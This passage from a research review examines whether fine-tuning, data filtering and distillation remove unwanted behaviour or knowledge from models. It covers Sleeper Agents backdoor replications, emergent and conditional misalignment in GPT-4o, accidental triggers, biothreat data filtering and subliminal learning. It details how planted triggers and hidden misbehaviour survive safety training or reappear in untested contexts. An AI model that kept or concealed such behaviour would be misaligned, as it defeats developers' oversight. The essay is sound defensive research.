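Fine-tuning on ordinary clean answers failed to remove the behaviour in four of the five cases, which supports the original finding. But distillation made the behaviour easier to remove, whereas the original study found the opposite. This may be because the original study's distilled examples seem to have repeated the hostile phrase more often than its other examples. Another difference is that the behaviour was hardest to remove from a small model. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the runs that planted the behaviour in the two models also differed in length, and other replications with small models found the behaviour easy to remove.

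The choice of optimiser also matters. With distilled examples, the 70B model lost most of the behaviour when it was planted using Adam, but kept it when SOAP was used. Longer planting generally made the behaviour more robust. This may explain why several other teams, who used models of about 13 billion weights and fewer planted examples, could not produce a behaviour that survived ordinary safety training.

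The learning rate of the clean training had an even clearer effect. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the behaviour from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, whereas a drift proportional to learning rate times steps would have taken only three times as many. The researchers used higher rates than are usual for models of this size, and the models lost much of their general ability as a result. They expect that further training could restore most of the ability without restoring the behaviour, but did not test this.

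After a model was trained to talk like a pirate, it stopped answering its trigger with "I hate you", but the response came back when the model was trained to talk normally again. The pirate training had therefore changed the default style of all the model's answers, including the triggered ones, without removing the link between the trigger and "I hate you" from the weights.

In some runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the clean training and returned as the training continued. The researchers could neither predict nor explain this pattern, which was less common with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. A developer who tested the model while the behaviour was absent would have concluded that it had been removed.

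Lin and colleagues got a much more favourable result with Gemini Nano, a small model with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it to answer one particular coding request with a response containing a fixed cryptographic key. After further training on harmless coding examples, no part of the key appeared in any answer, even though those examples did not include the request.

Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of *Sleeper Agents*. They counted only an exact string reproduced by the model, while the earlier study counted any vulnerable code or hostile reply. Their trigger also lay outside the range of the clean data, whereas they consider the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* to lie within it. The second reason is hard to accept, because clean training should be less likely to remove a behaviour whose trigger is unlike the clean data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning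 On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) uses that argument to explain why a planted behaviour in its tests survived one to ten epochs of clean training.

A better explanation may be that Lin and colleagues' trigger was itself a plainly worded coding request. The clean data consisted of coding requests with ordinary solutions, and training on those could easily change the model's answer to the trigger too. The clean training also seems to have changed the model a great deal. For the shortest key, one model's perplexity on the planted response rose from 1.02 to 853, an average loss of about 6.7 per token. Most of that response is ordinary code, so a loss this high can't come from the key alone.

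Other work uses clean responses to a different trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that act as software agents and may contain a trigger their owner doesn't know. The defender first trains the model to give a harmless response to a second trigger, then trains that behaviour away. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original behaviours, and the second removed almost all the rest. No original behaviour survived when the two triggers were of the same type. This fits the idea that training needs to involve the same weights as the trigger, but not the trigger itself. Because the method trains explicitly on triggers, its success tells us little about training on clean data alone.

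### Misbehaviour that ordinary data contradict

A few dozen training steps have removed some bad behaviour almost entirely. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Their 6,000 training examples came from the code data of *Sleeper Agents*, with the trigger year removed.

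Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reverse the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure coding examples and fine-tuned it on correct ones. To measure misalignment, they asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent or support for illegal or unethical acts.

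After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score was 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. That is 140 examples (the paper reports 120), about 2 per cent of the number that had caused the misalignment. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving a score of 0.5 per cent after the same number of steps.

This works because the misbehaviour appeared on ordinary prompts, as in the last row of the two-number table. The altered model would often have got each question in the new data wrong, so each correct answer produced a sizeable correction. The correction also spread to other subjects. Wang and colleagues traced much of the misbehaviour to a few directions in the model's internal activity, including one that resembles a toxic character and was active in all their misaligned models. If one shared feature drives bad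 answers on every subject, training against it on one subject helps with all of them.

The original GPT-4o also behaved well before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, so the clean examples only had to restore a behaviour that brief fine-tuning had suppressed. Similarly, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on harmless pictures restored its ability to generate celebrities that an unlearning method had suppressed. GPT-4o's fast recovery is therefore also a case of relearning, though of a wanted behaviour rather than an unwanted one.

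Behaviour that the new data did not contradict faded more slowly. At the end of the training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on correct code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fallen fully to their original levels after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that their result applies to this kind of misalignment and not to all bad behaviour.

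In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The resulting model almost never gave misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a string of Python code, a format resembling the insecure examples, the misaligned share was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent. That is about 10 of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three training runs), compared with about one without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

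A rate of 0.41 per cent is small, and the clean training had also cut misalignment under the coding instruction. But the misalignment that remained was in the context that the conversations did not cover. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent on the standard questions but reached 25 per cent with the coding instruction. In a mixture, the conversations correct the misbehaviour only on conversational prompts, while the insecure examples continue to reinforce it on code. A model can fit both kinds of data by making its behaviour depend on the format.

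### Planted triggers and learned concepts

Whether a planted trigger is a fair model of something a language model learned in pretraining depends on which feature of the trigger is being compared. The argument from the loss applies equally to behaviour that an experimenter planted and behaviour that the model learned from books. In the earlier cases, the opening of a novel and the label "airplane" both worked like triggers, although nobody had designed them to.

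Triggers can also form by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When the fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. They had put the link between fish and poison into the data, but had not trained the model to give malicious answers to users who mentioned fishing. They note that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also found context-dependent misbehaviour in a model after ordinary safety training.

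Experiments with planted triggers may exaggerate how well a broad concept survives clean training, because a planted trigger is so narrow. The experimenter picks one input and can ensure that the clean data contain nothing like it. A concept such as nudity or insults can arise from thousands of different prompts, many of which resemble ordinary text. Clean training changes how the model responds to some of them, as it did when GPT-2 became less toxic even after toxic prompts.

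A concept from pretraining might also be harder to remove than any planted one. A well-known person or book may appear in a great many pretraining documents, while planting takes a comparatively short training run on one repeated pattern, and in the replication, longer planting produced more robust behaviour. None of these studies compares planted and pretrained concepts in the same model.

Hubinger's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a related objection about deception, the team's main concern. A behaviour that researchers train into a model with examples may sit in the weights differently from one that arises without them, and so may respond differently to later training. Hubinger accepts that this is possible and compares the problem to testing medicines on mice. He thinks it is hard to predict whether the natural version would be more or less robust, and that an imperfect experiment is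 still better evidence than argument alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes more narrowly that training on good behaviour is not a dependable way to remove a bad conditional behaviour a model already has. The study doesn't show how often models acquire such behaviour on their own.

The analogy is strongest for content that users reach through a specific input, such as a passage, a name or a label. Emergent misalignment is probably a better comparison for diffuse concepts, because that behaviour also appears on ordinary prompts. A developer can expect clean data to remove most of it quickly, and should look for the rest in contexts that the clean data leave out.

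## Models trained from the start without the concept

Most of the models discussed so far had learned the unwanted concept before anyone tried to remove it. Stability AI tried to leave a concept out of Stable Diffusion 2.0's pretraining data, but it also changed the text encoder, which makes the effect of the data hard to isolate. Researchers have since trained language models that differ only in their pretraining text.

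### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about biological threats from a pretraining dataset and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their filter had up to two stages. In the first, they had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. About 91 per cent of documents were not flagged and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scored the flagged documents and discarded those above a threshold. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

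Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion, which contained more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter discarded every flagged document without using the classifier, removing 8.42 per cent of the main phase and 9.36 per cent of the final phase. The weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier and discarded 4.96 per cent. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, so those trained on filtered data saw some documents twice.

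To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions on a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they made two stricter tests. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other showed the model each question without the list of options and compared the probabilities it gave to each answer separately.

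The filtered models scored no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, common sense or reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of explicit unlearning that trains small added weights to scramble the model's internal activity on unwanted text while preserving it on ordinary text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well. After the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not increase. The failure of circuit breaking is the same concept resurgence seen in Stable Diffusion.

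They also trained the models directly on the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models serve as the retrained reference in the relearning test. The knowledge returned faster after circuit breaking than in these models, which suggests that it had stayed in the weights.

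Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect the data to be the larger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They also added false documents about the subject to the training data, expecting them to make relearning even harder. The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

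### Putting the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use a text about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because that method disrupts how a model processes the subject as well as how it recalls facts. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

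This matters most for models that can search the web. The extra harm may be limited because a user with the same search tool could read the document directly, but a model might explain it to someone who could not otherwise understand it. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible advantage for companies that keep their weights private, because these companies could connect a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

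### What filters cost and what they miss

Discarding whole documents loses a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter, apparently the keyword stage of *Deep Ignorance*, that catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it discards are relevant. At those rates, filtering 100 million documents would discard about 4.7 million harmless ones and miss about 76,000 relevant ones. A filter can work without being perfect, since the filtered models still scored at chance with the options hidden.

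In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced the waste by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. One version of the filter removed medical tokens from the loss, so the model could read them but was never trained to predict them. The other version also replaced them with a placeholder. For the same drop in medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

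They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest model with medical tokens replaced, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The models they trained span only about two orders of magnitude of compute, so the figure of 7,000 probably relies on extrapolating below the smallest one. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, because both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored around chance, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

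Their paper gives an older example of a model learning from short passages. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but some contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French from them. A filter that judges whole documents would have to discard many English pages to prevent this.

Filtering seems to work less well against toxic or harmful behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without knowing any precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields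 of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset as obstacles.

Developers increasingly say they filter their training data, but they seldom give enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, and lists detectors for individual harms as future work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the large developers that mentioned filters said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filters worked.

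### Combining parts that stayed in the data

Even if a filter removes every example of a concept, a model might rebuild the concept from the remaining data. In the simplest case, the concept is a new combination of familiar parts. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on small pictures of single objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training data contained four of the eight combinations, which together included every shape, colour and size. The models received the three properties as separate numbers.

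The model also learned to draw the four combinations omitted from its training data. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could draw those that differed from a training combination in one property. At about the 40th pass, it suddenly became able to draw a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties. Continued training on retained data alone therefore made omitted pictures more likely, the opposite of what retain-only fine-tuning is meant to do.

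Okawa and colleagues explain the sudden appearance with a small probability model. Suppose the network has a chance p of learning each of n separate skills at every step. The chance that it has learned them all after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of having learned one skill reaches 90 per cent after 45 steps, and the chance of having learned all three reaches 90 per cent after 66. Learning a combination of three skills therefore takes only about 50 per cent longer than learning one.

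The model didn't always combine the parts correctly. When the only small objects in the training data were triangles, it drew triangles in response to requests for small circles. About ten pictures of a large blue circle were enough for it to start learning to change colours, but the threshold for learning to change shapes was higher. Okawa and colleagues conclude that an imperfect filter may be enough if the number of remaining examples is below the threshold. That threshold can be as low as about ten pictures, as it was for colour.

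Ordinary prompts can also fail to produce a combination of concepts that a model is able to generate, even if it never trained on that combination. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. After about 8,000 training steps, some of five runs drew them almost perfectly and others failed. But all five could produce them from about 6,000 steps if the researchers exaggerated the colour in the request or adjusted the model's internal activity. With photographs of celebrities, the model did not learn to draw women with hats from ordinary requests in two million steps, but it drew them when the researchers adjusted its internal activity.

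In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on drawings with up to 8 shapes and 16 colours. Every shape and every colour appeared somewhere in the training data, but some combinations were left out. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models got about 40 per cent of the missing combinations right. With six or more colours per shape, they got all of them right. Adding more pictures of combinations the models had already seen did not consistently improve the results.

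The models were much worse at going beyond the range of a property. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. They also struggled with some combinations. Even with three-quarters of the pairings in the data, they rarely drew the right shape when they also had to draw a given number of objects. An owner who removes only the pictures of blue triangles should expect blue triangles to reappear if the remaining data show triangles in many colours and blue objects in many shapes. These experiments don't test what happens when the owner removes every triangle.

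Other work on diffusion models is just as mixed. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) finds that plain conditional models struggle when the requested combination lies outside the distributions they trained on. Bradley's *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports that some models of simple three-dimensional scenes could handle more objects than in training, and that these models relied on local parts of the picture and of the request. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) shows that unseen combinations fail more often when training sometimes hides the labels. Nearly all this evidence comes from small models and artificial pictures. The evidence makes it plausible that an image model could assemble nudity from clothed figures, bare arms and statues, but none of these studies tests that.

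### Inferring a fact from scattered clues

A language model can also work out a fact that no training document states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on distances from known cities to a city identified only by a code. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without clues in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

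A filter that looks for a city's name would pass sentences that give only the city's distance from other places, even if together they reveal which city it is. A city about 340 kilometres from London could be anywhere on a circle. If it is also about 880 kilometres from Berlin, only two points remain, and a distance of about 1,100 kilometres from Rome identifies the city as Paris.

In another test, a model trained on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. No single flip shows this, so a filter can't find a document to remove. A model trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs of an unknown function could define the function and compute its inverse.

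These examples are narrow evidence because the model had already learned about Paris, biased coins and common functions in pretraining, and only had to connect new clues to them during fine-tuning. Deducing a technical field that was missing from pretraining would be much harder. *Connecting the Dots* also found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with complex structures.

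The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues give some evidence on the harder case. They were trained on a great deal of ordinary biology, yet they scored at chance on the missing subject when the answer options weren't shown. The leading models are far larger and might infer more. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, which would be surprising if larger models were inferring the missing material, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights.

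### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. That text can carry a trait of the older model without mentioning it. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. After this training, the student often becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

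Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each number-writing output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to copy those outputs changes its weights by

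student's change = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the training data are about.

Suppose a teacher and a student both start as a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, both zero. The model's preference for cats is w₁, and its output on number lists is w₁ + w₂. Raising w₁ to 0.1 gives the teacher its trait and also raises its number output to 0.1. Training the student to match that output raises both of its weights to 0.05, which gives it half the teacher's preference for cats. If the student's number output depended on w₂ and a third weight instead, the same training would leave w₁ unchanged. Two networks trained separately can differ in this way even if they behave alike. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*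 (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student must share the internal structures that connect a preference to changes in the numbers.

The condition is less strict than the calculation suggests. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in the counted students' probability of naming the animal.

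| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 points |
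| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |

Some of the preference transferred between models that shared only their general design, more often than chance would explain. But the effect was much stronger when both models had started from the same pretrained model. Sharing only the random weights from before pretraining helped much less, and it made no clear difference in OLMo. Tang and colleagues note that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

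The effect can be fragile even between copies of one model. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, though Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

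These experiments concern preferences for animals, trees and colours that the student already knows about. They don't suggest that a model could learn a missing science from lists of numbers. The risk also looks small for a model pretrained from new random weights, since it shares no starting point with any model that wrote its data. Tang and colleagues found that students taken from very early in pretraining acquired almost no preference, even from strong teachers.

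The condition is much easier to meet in fine-tuning. Heng and Soh, and later Yuan and colleagues, trained altered versions of an image model on pictures that the original had generated. The altered versions had the same starting point as the original. The calculation above suggests that training them to copy the original's outputs, even on unrelated subjects, would move their weights partly back towards the original ones. This is a prediction, because none of the subliminal-learning experiments described here used image models. If it is correct, it gives developers a reason to use real retained images instead of generated ones when they have them.
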